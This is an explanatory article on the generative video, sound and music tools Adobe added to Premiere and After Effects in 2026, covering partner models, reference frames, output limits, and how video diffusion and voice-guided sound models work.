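# Generative video, sound and music in Adobe Premiere, and the AI Assistant in After Effects (September 2026)

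## What Adobe released in September 2026 and what led to it

Adobe Premiere is a program for editing video and sound. Adobe After Effects is a companion program for motion graphics (animated titles, logos, diagrams) and compositing, which combines several images into a single shot. On 8 September 2026 Adobe added generative AI features to both. An editor in Premiere can now mark an empty stretch of an edit, describe what belongs there, and have an AI model generate the video or sound to fill it. In After Effects, a chat-based agent called the AI Assistant works on a project in response to requests in ordinary language. Some of the models come from Firefly, the name of both Adobe's own family of generative models and the web app around them. Others are partner models, which companies such as Google make and Adobe offers inside its own programs.

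Adobe published the announcement *Generate and create directly in your timeline with new AI-powered innovations* just before IBC, the broadcasting industry's annual trade show in Amsterdam. It added video and sound-effect generation to the regular version of Premiere the same day. Music generation, generated background ambience, a set of audio repair tools and the After Effects assistant were in public beta, a pre-release version that any subscriber can install and test. Adobe moved the beta features into the regular programs in November, with version 27.0 of each, around the time of its MAX conference in Miami Beach.

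### A missing shot in an interview

An editor cutting a short interview with a baker does most of the work in Premiere's timeline, where clips lie from left to right in the order they will play. A clip is a single piece of video or sound, often a few seconds from a much longer recording. Clips sit on tracks, which are horizontal lanes stacked one above another, with picture on the video tracks and sound on the audio tracks. Where two video clips overlap in time, viewers normally see the one on the higher track, while the audio tracks all play together. Editors call one such arrangement a sequence, and a project can hold many.

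Halfway through, the baker stumbles and restarts a sentence. The editor cuts out the stumble, and the speech now sounds smooth, but the baker's head jumps to a different position at the cut. Editors usually hide the jump by placing another shot on the track above, such as three seconds of hands kneading dough, while the voice continues underneath. That covering shot is called a cutaway, and b-roll is the general term for supplementary footage.

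If nobody filmed the hands, the editor can license a stock shot, send a camera operator back to the bakery, or find another way to edit the passage. Adobe's announcement opens with a similar example, in which a missing b-roll shot sends the editor away from the timeline to search libraries and websites. With the new Generative Media Tool, the editor drags across the gap on the track, types a prompt (a description of the shot) and gets a generated clip there, which can be trimmed and moved like any other. The older options remain available alongside generation, as the post-production magazine Digital Production noted in *Adobe Puts a Prompt Layer Across Pro Video* (2026).

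### What shipped in September and what followed in November

Adobe's release notes for Premiere list two generators under version 26.5, the September release, and the others under 27.0. The table shows the main features of both programs. "Shipping" means a feature is in the regular version.

| Feature | September 2026 (26.5) | November 2026 (27.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Video | Shipping | Shipping |
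| Generate Sound Effects | Shipping | Shipping, with a new button to sync effects to the picture |
| Generate Music | Public beta | Shipping |
| Generate Soundscape (layered ambience and timed effects to match the picture) | Public beta | Shipping |
| Generate Image | Not in the announcement | Shipping |
| Enhance Audio, Separate Crosstalk, automatic ducking (audio repair and mixing) | Public beta | Shipping |
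| AI Assistant in Premiere | Public beta, since June | Shipping |
| AI Assistant in After Effects | Public beta | Shipping |
| Color Mode (colour grading) | Public beta | Shipping |
| Generative Remove (erases objects from a shot) | Not in the announcement | Beta |
| Control of Premiere and After Effects by outside AI agents | Not in the announcement | Preview only |

The regular version of Premiere thus had two of the four announced generators in September. Later that month Adobe released version 26.5.1, whose only listed change was clearer information about how the tool uses credits, the units in which Adobe charges for generation.

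Version 27.0 added the last of these features but also raised the hardware requirements. It needs Windows 11 version 24H2 or later with a supported graphics processor, or an Apple silicon Mac running macOS 15 or later, according to Monahan's post *Welcome to Adobe Premiere 27.0!* on Adobe's user forum. Macs with Intel processors cannot run it, so their owners cannot use the release versions of the features that left beta in November. Even on a suitable machine, access to the generative features can depend on the customer's plan, account type, region and language.

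Published accounts disagree about the current status of the After Effects assistant. It was in private beta on 18 June, when Adobe's *More time to spend on your craft* (2026) announced a public beta of the assistant in Premiere. The After Effects assistant entered public beta on 8 September. Adobe's *What's new in After Effects* lists it under the November release and not the September one, as one would expect of a feature that was still in beta in September. Adobe had begun releasing the new version in stages by 7 November, according to its *After Effects 2027 (27.0) is on its way!*, which lists the assistant first among the new features. Neither the current help page, Adobe's *After Effects AI Assistant overview*, nor Adobe's *Premiere AI Assistant FAQs* of 20 November carries a beta label.

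By contrast, Stout's *Adobe MAX 2026 Premiere updates*, a report on the trade site RedShark News, still labels both assistants "beta" on the day of the conference. Adobe's documentation is the better guide to what its installers contain, and it lists both assistants as part of the regular release since 27.0.

Adobe hides the After Effects assistant in regions where it does not offer the underlying AI services. In companies, an administrator must assign users the right role before the After Effects assistant is turned on for them, but the Premiere assistant is on by default and an administrator can turn it off.

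At MAX on 10 November, Adobe (2026) presented the assistants as one "Creative Agent" that now works across Premiere, After Effects, Illustrator, InDesign and the review service Frame.io. In Premiere, it can now apply effects to every clip in a sequence, follow a masked subject through a shot, and adjust colour and exposure across a whole sequence.

Adobe also previewed a way for other companies' agents to operate its programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. An agent such as Claude or ChatGPT would make changes in a Premiere or After Effects project file on the user's computer, and the user could still edit the layers and sequences by hand. Stout reports that customers will get this in early 2027.

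Stout and Beier (2026), in *Adobe MAX 2026*, list an audio tool from the conference called Separate Sound Source, which isolates individual elements in a noisy recording. It is missing from the release notes for 27.0 and from the longer feature list Adobe published with them, so it may still be in beta.

Apart from generative AI, the two releases added Color Mode, a workspace for adjusting colour beside the edit, and redesigned the Properties and Effects panels. Editors can now build a sequence from selected lines of a transcript, and all Frame.io accounts can stream cloud footage at full resolution. The releases also support more cameras.

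### From the 2024 preview to the Generative Media Tool

Adobe had shown the main idea more than two years before, on 15 April 2024, when it previewed three generative tools for Premiere Pro (Adobe, 2024). (Adobe dropped the "Pro" in January 2026, as Digital Production's *Premiere drops the “Pro” and picks up some serious AI* (2026) reported, and older sources use the longer name.) One tool would lengthen existing clips, and another would add objects to a shot or remove them. The third, Text to Video, would generate new footage inside Premiere from a typed prompt or reference images, and Adobe named b-roll as one of its uses. All three were to run on a Firefly video model that Adobe was still developing, and Adobe expected them in Premiere Pro by the end of that year.

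The same preview included what Adobe called "early explorations" of models from other companies. In one, video models from OpenAI and Runway generated b-roll for an edit. In another, a model from Pika Labs added a few seconds to the end of a shot. Adobe argued that thousands of models would emerge, each strong in its own niche, and that editors would want to use them without leaving their editing program.

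Adobe delivered much of this, though late. The regular version of Premiere gained the ability to generate new footage on the timeline in September 2026, about 29 months after the preview. Of the three outside companies in the 2024 demonstration, only Runway was among the partners Adobe named at the launch, along with Google, Kling and Luma. Object removal was still in beta in November 2026.

The clip-lengthening tool, Generative Extend, arrived first. It generates extra frames that continue a shot past the end of the recording, so that an editor can hold on a face longer or have enough footage for a dissolve. Adobe announced a beta at its MAX conference on 14 October 2024, together with the first version of the Firefly video model. It released the finished tool in April 2025 with Premiere Pro 25.2. The tool could add up to two seconds of video with sound, or ten seconds of sound alone, and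 it worked in 4K, while the beta had been limited to Full HD, as PetaPixel's *Adobe Premiere Pro Update Adds 4K Generative Extend* (2025) reported.

A two-second extension is enough to smooth many cuts, but Generative Extend needs an existing shot to work from. In the bakery interview, it could lengthen the end of the shot of the baker's face, but it could not create the shot of the hands that nobody filmed. Adobe has continued to expand the tool within these limits. Since version 26.5, it has accepted footage of any aspect ratio, from 360p to 4K, at 12 to 60 frames a second. Since version 27.0, it can create the missing frames when a clip is too short for the transition an editor applies.

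Until September 2026, Adobe put most of its new AI tools into the Firefly web app's video editor rather than Premiere, according to No Film School's *Adobe Unveils New Generative Media Tool in Premiere, Plus More AI-Powered Updates*. By late 2025, Premiere's mobile app could generate sound effects from a typed description, according to Adobe Research's account of that year's MAX. In April 2026, Adobe added controls to the Firefly editor for noise, reverb and the balance between speech, music and ambience (Adobe, 2026). Enhance Audio, which was in the Premiere beta five months later, offers similar controls.

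The Generative Media Tool then appeared in the Premiere beta in July 2026. Digital Production's *Adobe Premiere Beta Adds Generative Media Tool* describes a version with two functions, video and sound effects, the same two that shipped in September. Music and soundscapes entered public beta at the September launch and reached the regular version two months later.

### Familiar generators in a new place

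Given this history, reviewers did not treat the generators themselves as news. RedShark News wrote that the four functions "will be familiar to anyone who has used Firefly tools recently". No Film School found the direction unsurprising after several years of AI features from Adobe, but called their arrival in Premiere and After Effects "a bit new".

Generating b-roll in the timeline takes fewer steps than generating it in a web app, because the clip appears directly in the gap where the editor needs it. With a web app, the editor had to leave the edit, describe the shot in a browser, download the result, import it into the project and trim it to fit. An editor who wanted to compare several models might have to repeat this on several websites, each with its own upload form and bill.

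Premiere automatically matches the sequence's shape and settings to the nearest options that the chosen model supports, and it can sample stills from neighbouring shots as a visual guide for the model. The prompt, settings and stills stay attached to the finished clip, so a colleague who opens the project later can see how it was made and generate it again. In September, Digital Production gave most weight to this side of the release and called the interface Adobe's bigger shift.

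That argument is about convenience and does not imply better pictures. Reaching a partner's model through Premiere does not make the model stronger, and a generated shot with the right colours may still show the wrong bakery. Digital Production similarly noted that sampled stills give a model visual context but do not guarantee that geography, objects or movement will carry over from one shot to the next. The magazine argued that the tool reduces interruptions and makes models easier to compare, but gave no timings to show how much an editor gains.

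Offering the models inside the editing software also changes Adobe's position. The panel where an editor picks a model also shows the price of the generation, and Adobe takes the payment whichever company made the model. Digital Production described the company as "a model broker as much as a software vendor". A production that once chose its AI services separately can now get several of them through its editing software, on terms that Adobe sets. The magazine advised studios to budget for those models, test them and control access to them as they would with any other technical dependency.

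## Filling a gap in the timeline with generated video

Generate Video has been part of the regular version of Premiere since September 2026. When the editor marks a gap with the Generative Media Tool, a floating panel called the generative task bar opens beside the marked range. The editor describes the shot and chooses a model in this panel.

### From a marked range to a clip

The Generative Media Tool shares a slot in Premiere's toolbar with Generative Extend, which lengthens existing shots. A long press on the icon switches between the two. With the Generative Media Tool active, the editor drags across an empty stretch of a video track to mark a range. Digital Production wrote in September that the editor can move, trim and snap this range much like a clip. In the bakery interview, the editor could lay a three-second range over the point where the baker's head jumps and shift it by a few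 frames before paying for anything.

The editor can then give the model reference frames, which are stills from the project's footage that the new shot should resemble. According to ProVideo Coalition (2026), a trade site for video professionals, the editor uses an eyedropper to sample them directly from the timeline or from the Program Monitor, the window that shows the edited picture.

According to *How to Generate B-Roll and Sound Effects in Premiere Pro* (2026), a guide from Vagon, which rents out cloud workstations, Adobe's instructions describe three ways to use these frames. If the editor supplies a first frame, the new shot starts from that picture. If the editor supplies a first and a last frame, the model generates the movement between them, for instance from a closed oven door to an open one. The editor can also supply one or more general references, which show a place, product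 or style without fixing how the shot begins.

Nobody filmed the baker's hands, so the editor has no suitable first frame for the kneading shot. A still of the baker behind the counter could serve as a general reference for the apron, the worktop and the light from the window. Vagon recommends a small set of clear, consistent stills. A blurred frame gives the model little detail, and frames with different lighting or product colours give it conflicting information.

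The editor then writes a prompt, which can be short. In *Premiere's new AI tools, explained by Adobe*, Pennington quotes Adobe product specialist Anton Knoblach as saying that "sometimes a one-sentence prompt can be great", whereas early video models needed complex ones. Knoblach reasons that people who work in film and video already know how to describe a shot. For the bakery, an editor might write, "Close-up of hands kneading dough on a floured wooden counter, soft window light from the left, static camera." This covers the subject, action, framing, light and camera movement. Adobe publishes advice on writing prompts for Firefly but relies on other companies' documentation for their models, so an editor who switches models may have to rephrase the prompt.

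The remaining settings depend on the model and can include resolution, aspect ratio, frame rate, duration and seed. The seed is a number that sets the random starting point of a generation. Keeping the same seed while changing one phrase of the prompt makes it easier to see what that phrase does, and a new seed gives a different result from the same prompt.

The task bar shows how many generative credits the current combination will use. When the editor clicks Generate, Premiere sends the prompt and any reference frames to a cloud service, so the tool needs an internet connection. The result appears in the marked range as an ordinary clip.

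### How closely the clip fits the sequence

ProVideo Coalition reports that Premiere matches the model's settings to the sequence, so the generated clip has the right resolution and aspect ratio for the edit. This works only if the model supports that resolution and aspect ratio. If it doesn't, the nearest available option can be quite different.

A 4K sequence, for example, measures 3840 by 2160 pixels, but the highest resolution Adobe lists for Google's Veo 3.1 is 1080p (1920 by 1080). An editor has to double the clip's width and height to fill the frame, so it will probably look softer than the camera footage on either side. Luma's models go up to 4K, so an editor finishing in 4K has a reason to try them first.

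The shape of the picture can cause a similar problem. When Adobe's Firefly video model entered public beta in February 2025, it offered only the 16:9 format of ordinary television and its vertical counterpart, 9:16 (Thacker, 2025). If a model supports nothing wider than 16:9 and the editor is working in the 2.39:1 format common in cinema, about a quarter of the generated picture's height falls outside the frame. The editor should therefore prompt for a composition that still works after cropping.

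Frame rates differ between models too. A clip generated at 24 frames a second is one frame short for every second of a sequence running at 25, the usual rate for European television. By default, Premiere repeats one frame each second, which viewers may notice as a slight stutter when the camera moves smoothly.

Models generate clips in set durations, so the clip may run longer than the gap. The editor can often use the extra footage to choose the best part of the movement or to leave enough material for a dissolve.

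### Files, variations and the AI badge

Premiere saves each generated clip and its variations in a folder associated with the project, and the editor can choose where that folder goes. The clips also appear in the project in a bin (a folder for clips) named Generation history. The editor can therefore return to earlier attempts after picking a favourite, for example when a director asks to see the alternatives.

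Every generated clip on the timeline carries an AI badge, a small sparkle icon. Clicking it reopens the task bar with the original prompt, settings and reference frames. If the kneading looks too fast, the editor can add "slowly" to the prompt and generate again. A colleague who takes over the project can use the badge too. Digital Production considered this far better than receiving an unexplained MP4 file, but described the badge as a practical "breadcrumb trail" and not a full record of the shot's origin.

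Regenerating a clip also depends on a model that runs on a remote server. The model's maker can change it, and Adobe can remove it from the menu. If either happens, the colleague would still have the finished clip and its prompt but might be unable to make a matching second shot.

The type of account can also prevent an editor from regenerating a shot. In July 2026, some models were open only to individual customers while Adobe reviewed them for business plans, according to its *Generative Media Tool (beta) FAQ*. A freelancer could therefore give a company a shot that its staff can play and trim but cannot regenerate with the same model.

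### How a video model turns noise into a shot

Most current video models start with random noise, like the static on an old television, and change it step by step into moving pictures. One example is Wan 2.1, which Alibaba released in 2025. It is not in Premiere's menu, but anyone can download it, and the technical report *Wan: Open and Advanced Large-Scale Video Generative Models* describes how it was trained.

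Raw video contains too much data for such a model to process directly. Five seconds at 1280 by 720 pixels and 16 frames a second contain about 224 million colour values. Wan therefore uses a separate network to compress the video, reducing its width and height by a factor of eight and the number of frames by a factor of about four. This leaves about 4.8 million numbers for the same five seconds. Wan generates video entirely in this compressed form, and a decoder then converts the result into ordinary frames.

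For training, the developers take a compressed clip, mix it with random noise, and give the mixture to a neural network together with a caption. The network has to predict the difference between the clean clip and the noise. The formula for its error is:

L(θ) = E ‖ u(xₜ, c, t; θ) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

Here x₁ is the compressed clip and x₀ is random noise of the same size. The number t, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions of the mixture xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, which is pure noise at t = 0 and the clean clip at t = 1. The caption, which a language model has converted into numbers, is c, and the network's adjustable weights are θ. The network's prediction is u, and the correct answer is x₁ − x₀.

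The double bars and the small 2 mean that the difference between the prediction and the correct answer is squared for every number in the clip, and the squares are added up. E is the average of this sum over many clips, samples of noise and values of t. The result, L(θ), is the overall error, and training adjusts the weights to make it as small as possible.

Suppose one number is 0.8 in the clean clip and −0.4 in the noise. The network should predict 1.2, the change from the noise value to the clean one. At t = 0.25, the mixture's value is −0.1 and three quarters of that change remains. Adding 0.75 times 1.2 to −0.1 gives 0.8, the clean value.

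When an editor asks for a new shot, the software starts with noise alone, and the network predicts a direction towards video that fits the prompt. The first prediction is a blurry average of many possible shots, so the software takes only a small step in that direction before running the network again. It repeats this a few dozen times. Wan generates all the frames of a clip together, which helps keep movement smooth. A different seed produces different noise and so a different shot.

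Such systems commonly run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions so that the result follows the prompt more closely. If the prompt is "kneading dough", this pushes the picture further towards kneading than the prediction with the prompt would on its own.

A reference image is an additional input. The version of Wan that animates a still receives the compressed image as its first frame, followed by blank frames and a mask that marks which frame to keep. Another network summarises the image's content as numbers that influence the entire clip. A last frame can be added in the same way, with the mask marking both frames. The image is present at every step, so its colours and objects can shape the whole shot.

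Training rewards predictions that fit the example footage, given the caption and any reference image, but the formula doesn't measure whether the result accurately shows a particular place. If the reference shows only the front of a bakery, the model fills in the back with something typical of bakeries.

Adobe trained its Firefly video model on Adobe Stock and public domain material, not on users' files or media found online, as TechRadar's *Game-changing AI comes to Adobe Premiere Pro* reported. The first public beta generated clips of up to five seconds at up to 1080p, and the Firefly web app accepted prompts of up to 1,000 characters, according to Thacker. Those limits date from February 2025 and may no longer apply.

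Adobe's launch announcement and FAQ for the tool do not give the model's architecture, size, amount of training footage or scores on any public test. The model may well work much like Wan, since the approach is common, but neither document confirms this.

### The models available in Premiere

Adobe's partner-model page of 4 December 2026 lists eleven models from four outside companies for Generate Video in Premiere. Firefly is also available. The resolutions and sound options in the table come from Adobe's list of credit rates, which covers several of its programs, so Premiere may not offer all of them.

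| Model | Maker | Resolutions | Sound with the video | Main difference for an editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 720p, 1080p | Optional | Realistic motion |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | Google | 720p, 1080p | Optional | Costs less than Veo 3.1 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | Not listed | Not listed | Accepts several references, including video |
| Ray2 | Luma | 540p to 4K | None listed | 4K output |
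| Ray3 | Luma | 360p to 4K | None listed | Standard or high dynamic range |
| Ray3.14 | Luma | 360p to 4K | None listed | Costs less than Ray3 |
| Ray3.14 HDR | Luma | 360p to 4K | None listed | High dynamic range |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | Kuaishou | 1080p | None listed | Fast, suited to single shots |
| Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou | 720p, 1080p | Optional | Several shots with consistent characters |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Kuaishou | 720p, 1080p | Optional | More control over complex scenes |
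| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 480p, 720p, 1080p | Not listed | Works from reference material |

High dynamic range (HDR) video can show a wider span between dark and bright than standard video. Without generated video in HDR, an editor finishing a programme in HDR would have to place a standard shot among brighter, more detailed ones.

Adobe's page does not list clip lengths for these models. In their makers' own services, Veo 3.1 generates clips of four, six or eight seconds, Kling 2.5 Turbo generates clips of five or ten, and Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 can reach 15. Google, Luma and Kuaishou also let users set both the first and last frames in their own services. Premiere may not offer all of these options, and the task bar shows which apply to the selected model.

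These lengths are ample for a cutaway during an interview, which seldom needs generated sound because the speaker's voice continues underneath. Generated sound is more useful for a shot that stands alone, such as waves breaking on a beach. An editor who needs precise control can leave it off and create the sound effects separately.

Adobe's published list of partners has changed since the launch. In July, the beta FAQ listed Google, Kling and Luma. The announcement of 8 September added Runway, and a screenshot that Digital Production published the same day shows Runway Gen-4.5 in a menu of video models.

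But the 4 December page lists no Runway video model for Premiere. It lists Gen-4.5 only for Firefly's web tools, and the older Runway Gen-4 appears in Premiere as an image generator. Seedance 2.0, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, is on the December list but was not in the September announcement.

Adobe doesn't explain on the page why Runway is missing. It may have withdrawn the model or held it back after the demonstration, or the page may be incomplete. Since the page is the most recent and most detailed of these documents, an editor should not count on Runway video in Premiere. Adobe also warns on the page that the selection varies by country or region.

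Premiere does not have the newest version of every model. Adobe lists Kling 4.0 Omni, Seedance 2.5 and Gemini Omni Flash 1.2 for Firefly but not for Premiere. Kling 4.0 Omni lets the user set ten keyframes (points at which the user fixes what the picture should show). Kling and Seedance make clips of up to 30 seconds, and Gemini makes clips of up to 15 seconds. An editor who wants a long continuous shot may therefore still have to generate it in the Firefly web app and import the file.

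Adobe's descriptions are also of limited help in choosing between the models in Premiere. The company says it selects partners using independent benchmarks and its own evaluations, but the descriptions include no scores. It describes Veo 3.1 as suited to "realistic motion" and Ray3 as offering high aesthetic quality and realistic motion, and an editor can't tell from this which is better at hands and dough. For now, the practical way to find out is to run the same prompt through two or three models, paying for each attempt.

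### A drone shot in the desert

Adobe demonstrated the tool to journalists with an edit that was missing an aerial shot. According to Digital Camera World's *Nearly nine in ten creators accelerate the growth of their business*, the existing footage appeared to come from a desert in the American Southwest. Knoblach selected a few clips for the model to sample and generated a drone shot to fill the gap. The magazine's reporter thought the shot looked as if it came from the same landscape. It also matched the colour grade, the adjustment of colour and contrast that gives a film its look.

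The article does not give Knoblach's prompt, the model or the number of attempts, but an editor could approach a similar shot this way. Suppose a 1080p, 16:9 sequence has a six-second gap between a wide view of the desert and a closer shot of a car. The editor drags across the gap on the video track, and the task bar opens.

The editor uses the eyedropper to sample the wide view for its rocks and sky, and the closer shot for the colour of the ground, then adds both as general references. Using the wide view as a first frame would make the new shot begin at ground level, but it is meant to start in the air.

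The prompt could read: "Drone shot flying slowly forward over an empty desert road, red rock ridges in the distance, low evening sun from the left." The sun's direction matters because shadows falling the other way would make the insert noticeable. The editor then picks a model that supports 1080p, such as Veo 3.1, checks that Premiere has selected 16:9, looks at the cost, and clicks Generate.

Once the clip is generated, the editor plays it together with the shots before and after it. A clip that looks good alone may still move in the wrong direction or show the road bending away from where the car is heading. If the drone flies too fast, the editor can click the AI badge, change the wording and try again. If the shot works but runs eight seconds, the editor can trim it to the best six.

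As of version 27.0, the Generative Media Tool can also make still images, so the editor could first generate an aerial still of the desert and place it on the timeline. Once the composition looks right, the editor could sample the still as the first frame of the video. The composition is easier to change before any movement is involved.

### Testing the claim of context-aware output

Adobe calls the clips that Premiere generates "context-aware" and says that reference frames help them better match the visual context of the surrounding edit. Knoblach made a stronger claim in the interview with Pennington, who writes that the generated clip matches the project's colour grade, lens characteristics, lighting and aspect ratio.

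Premiere copies the aspect ratio from the sequence as closely as the model allows, without analysing the picture. A still gives the model direct evidence of the grade and lighting, such as how warm the colours are and how hard the shadows fall. It also shows some traces of the lens, such as a blurred background or curved lines near the edges, which the model can imitate without information about which lens was used.

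The desert demonstration supports the claim about colour and general appearance, but it is weak evidence of how often the method succeeds. Adobe chose the example, and Digital Camera World's reporter acknowledged seeing "choice examples".

Reference frames taken from the ground don't show most of the terrain that a drone would film, so the model in the demonstration had to make it up. The real road may turn left behind the first ridge while the generated one goes straight on, even if the colours match.

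Digital Production, which raised this problem at the launch, also warned about brand accuracy and physical plausibility. The magazine called context awareness "a starting condition, not a QC result", meaning someone still has to do the quality control.

Whether such errors matter depends on the shot's purpose. Most viewers of a car commercial will accept an invented desert that has the right light. A film about a dispute over desert land needs to show the actual road and ridges, and a generated view could mislead the audience even if nobody notices it. The bakery interview falls between the two. A viewer may take any pair of floury hands for the baker's, but the baker's family might notice a missing ring.

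Shots of products leave the least room for error. A generated bottle can have the right colour and outline but the wrong lettering on its label. Digital Production gives the example of a client who knows every stitch on a jacket, and contrasts shots that feature the product with brief inserts behind a title, where small mistakes may pass. Vagon also considers generated b-roll a poor substitute when a project needs documentary truth, an exact product or continuity across several shots, but its guide illustrates the process with a hypothetical desk lamp and reports no tests of the models.

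Continuity is difficult even between two generated clips. Each new request can start from different noise, so a second aerial shot may have different ridges from the first. The editor can reduce the mismatch by using a frame from the first clip as a reference for the second. That frame shows only one view of the invented place, so the model still has no information about the rest of its layout.

The "context" the tool uses is also narrower than the word may suggest, and it depends largely on which frames the editor picks. According to Adobe's FAQ, the cloud models use the text prompt and any reference images or videos the user supplies. By this account, the model does not analyze the rest of the sequence or its story. If the editor samples no frames, the model receives a written description and the chosen settings, much as it would on a website.

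### Hands-on results and the H.264 limit

Scott Simmons, an editor who tried the July beta for ProVideo Coalition, had mixed results generating clips that might be usable in an edit. Even with models that accepted reference frames, Simmons found it difficult to get something "truly useful". Simmons expected the tool to be most helpful for placeholder clips, which fill a spot in a rough cut until the final shot arrives, and perhaps for quick b-roll.

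A placeholder only has to communicate an idea to the director. The generated drone shot is good enough if it shows that an aerial view improves the scene, even if the crew later films the real desert. A shot for the finished programme has to withstand much closer inspection.

Simmons did not publish the prompts, name the models behind the disappointing clips or count the attempts, so the review gives no success rate. The available models may also have improved since July. The review is still better evidence of how the tool performs in everyday use than the desert demonstration, because Simmons did not work from examples that Adobe had selected. Simmons attributed the difficulty to generative video in general, not to Premiere, and still welcomed having the tool in the timeline.

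The beta also delivered every video as an MP4 file in H.264, a format designed to keep files small. Simmons wanted more professional formats such as 10-bit ProRes, which many editors use while finishing a programme. Ordinary H.264 video stores 8 bits for each colour channel, or 256 levels of brightness, while 10-bit video stores 1,024 levels. When an editor makes strong colour adjustments to H.264 video, a smooth evening sky can break up into bands, and the heavier compression can leave blocky patches in the shadows. The desert shot could show both problems if its colours needed much correction to match the camera footage.

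Converting the clip to ProRes afterwards would not restore detail that the original file lacks. According to Simmons, Adobe knows that editors want better formats, but much of what it can offer depends on the companies that make the models.

The limit probably still applies. Adobe's feature lists for versions 26.5 and 27.0 include new types of media that the tool can generate, but no additional file format for generated video. Luma's HDR models make this less certain, since HDR normally needs at least 10 bits per channel. Premiere could receive HDR clips in the 10-bit variant of H.264 or in another format. An editor who plans to use these models should check the properties of a short test clip before generating a whole set of shots.

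## Generating sound effects and ambience, and repairing recorded sound

If the baker stops talking during the shot of hands kneading dough, viewers will expect to hear the dough hit the counter. An editor can search a library for a recording, or a production can hire a Foley artist, who performs sounds in time with the picture. Foley artists often use objects that have nothing to do with the scene. *Video-Guided Foley Sound Generation with Multimodal Controls* (Chen, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) mentions coconut shells for horses' hooves and cracking celery for breaking bones.

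Premiere has two cloud-based generators for sound effects and ambience. Generate Sound Effects, which has been in the regular version since September 2026, makes an effect from a written description. Generate Soundscape makes background sound from the picture alone. It was in public beta in September and reached the regular version in November.

### A jacket zip performed by voice

To add an effect, the editor drags the Generative Media Tool across an empty stretch of an audio track and types a prompt in the task bar. As ProVideo Coalition noted of the July beta, there is no menu of models, because Adobe's own audio model makes all the effects. Each request returns four variations, which the editor plays against the picture before picking one. According to Adobe's release notes, the tool does not support 5.1 surround tracks, so an editor working in surround has to generate the effect on another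 kind of track.

A prompt such as "metal zip on a leather jacket" describes the sound but doesn't specify its timing. The actor may close the zip in one quick pull or stop halfway up. Such timing is easier to imitate vocally than to describe, so Generate Sound Effects also accepts an optional voice recording, which guides the rhythm, timing and intensity of the result.

In Adobe's press demonstration, Knoblach recorded a drawn-out vocal "zip". Digital Camera World reported that the tool returned a selection of jacket zips that followed the length and cadence of the voice. The guide can also be a sound other than a voice. Knoblach told Pennington that an editor can snap their fingers and get footsteps, and called such a recording "my human performance".

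Adobe's *Generate Sound effects*, which gives instructions for the same function in the Firefly web editor, explains how to time the performance. The user moves the playhead (the marker for the current frame) to the point where the sound should begin and presses Record. After a countdown from three, the picture plays without sound while the user performs. The web editor's results can last up to 30 seconds, though Premiere's limit may differ. The function is older than the desktop tool. Premiere's iPhone app had a "Perform the sound" option by October 2025, according to Adobe's *Generate sound effects* (2025).

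A zip is a favourable example because a mouth can imitate its buzz quite closely, whereas breaking glass would be a harder test. Even a convincing effect needs mixing, and Digital Production pointed out that someone still has to decide on perspective and loudness. If the actor stands across the street, a zip that sounds an inch from the microphone will seem wrong even if it is perfectly timed.

### How a voice can steer a sound model

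*Sketch2Sound* (Flores García, Nieto and colleagues, 2024), from Adobe Research and Northwestern University, describes one way to do this in detail. Its model follows the changing loudness, pitch and brightness of a recording. Brightness depends on the balance between low and high frequencies, and the researchers measure it with the spectral centroid, the "centre of mass" of the frequencies present at a given moment. A hiss, for example, has a higher centroid than a dull thud.

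For a spoken "zzzzip", the loudness curve shows when the sound starts, swells and stops. The brightness curve stays high during the buzz, and the pitch curve may rise towards the end. The prompt specifies that the sound should be a metal zip, which the curves don't show.

The underlying model generates sound from text much as Wan generates video, starting from noise and working on compressed data. One second of sound at 48 kHz, a standard rate in video work, contains 48,000 values. A separate network reduces them to 40 frames of 64 numbers each, or 2,560 numbers. Each audio frame covers 25 milliseconds, a little over half the length of a film frame.

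The researchers add the voice's curves directly to the noisy sound:

z′ = z + p(c)

Here z is the noisy, compressed sound, and c holds the loudness, brightness and pitch measurements for every frame. The function p is a small trained layer that converts these measurements into numbers of the same form as z. The model adds these numbers to z frame by frame, so a loud burst half a second into the voice recording affects the generated sound at the same point.

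The researchers trained this system on existing sounds, so they did not need thousands of recordings of people imitating zips and explosions. They measured each sound's curves and gave them to the model with the caption. The curves helped the model reconstruct the sound, so it learned to use them. The researchers also left out individual curves at random, which lets a user supply loudness alone. Adapting a finished text-to-sound model in this way took 40,000 extra training steps.

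A voice wavers in ways that a zip doesn't, and if the model copies every flutter, the effect starts to sound like a person talking. The researchers therefore smooth the curves with a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle one of the values around it. If five successive loudness values are −30, −29, −12, −28 and −30 decibels, the median is −29, so the filter replaces the −12, a one-frame click, with −29. The filter keeps a rise that fills most of the window. The window can cover up to 25 frames, or about 0.6 seconds, and a wider one gives the model more freedom.

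The researchers tested the system on VimSketch, a collection of about 12,000 vocal imitations with text descriptions. Each version of the model generated 10,000 sounds of up to five seconds. In the table, the first three columns of figures show how much the generated sounds differed from the vocal imitations. The text score comes from a network that rates how well a sound fits a description. The last column compares the generated sounds as a group with 40,000 professional sound effects.

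| What guided the model | Loudness error (dB) | Brightness error (semitones) | Pitch error (semitones) | Fit with the text (higher is better) | Distance from professional effects (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 13.41 | 10.34 | 13.91 | 0.273 | 2.57 |
| Text and loudness | 3.88 | 10.37 | 12.45 | 0.230 | 2.69 |
| Text and all three curves, smoothed | 3.60 | 4.43 | 1.49 | 0.211 | 2.51 |
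| Text and all three curves, not smoothed | 1.87 | 3.21 | 0.45 | 0.152 | 3.53 |

With text alone, the pitch of the results was on average more than an octave away from the voice. With all three curves, the error fell to one and a half semitones, where a semitone is the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano. The loudness curve by itself removed most of the loudness error, so it may be enough for an editor who only cares about when a sound starts, swells and stops.

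The results fit the prompt less well when the model followed the voice. With all three smoothed curves, the text score fell by almost a quarter, from 0.273 to 0.211. Flores García and colleagues considered the difference nearly negligible in most cases, but they relied on automatic scores and their own listening, with no independent panel. Without smoothing, the model followed the voice most closely but scored worst for text and quality, and the researchers described its output as "speechlike".

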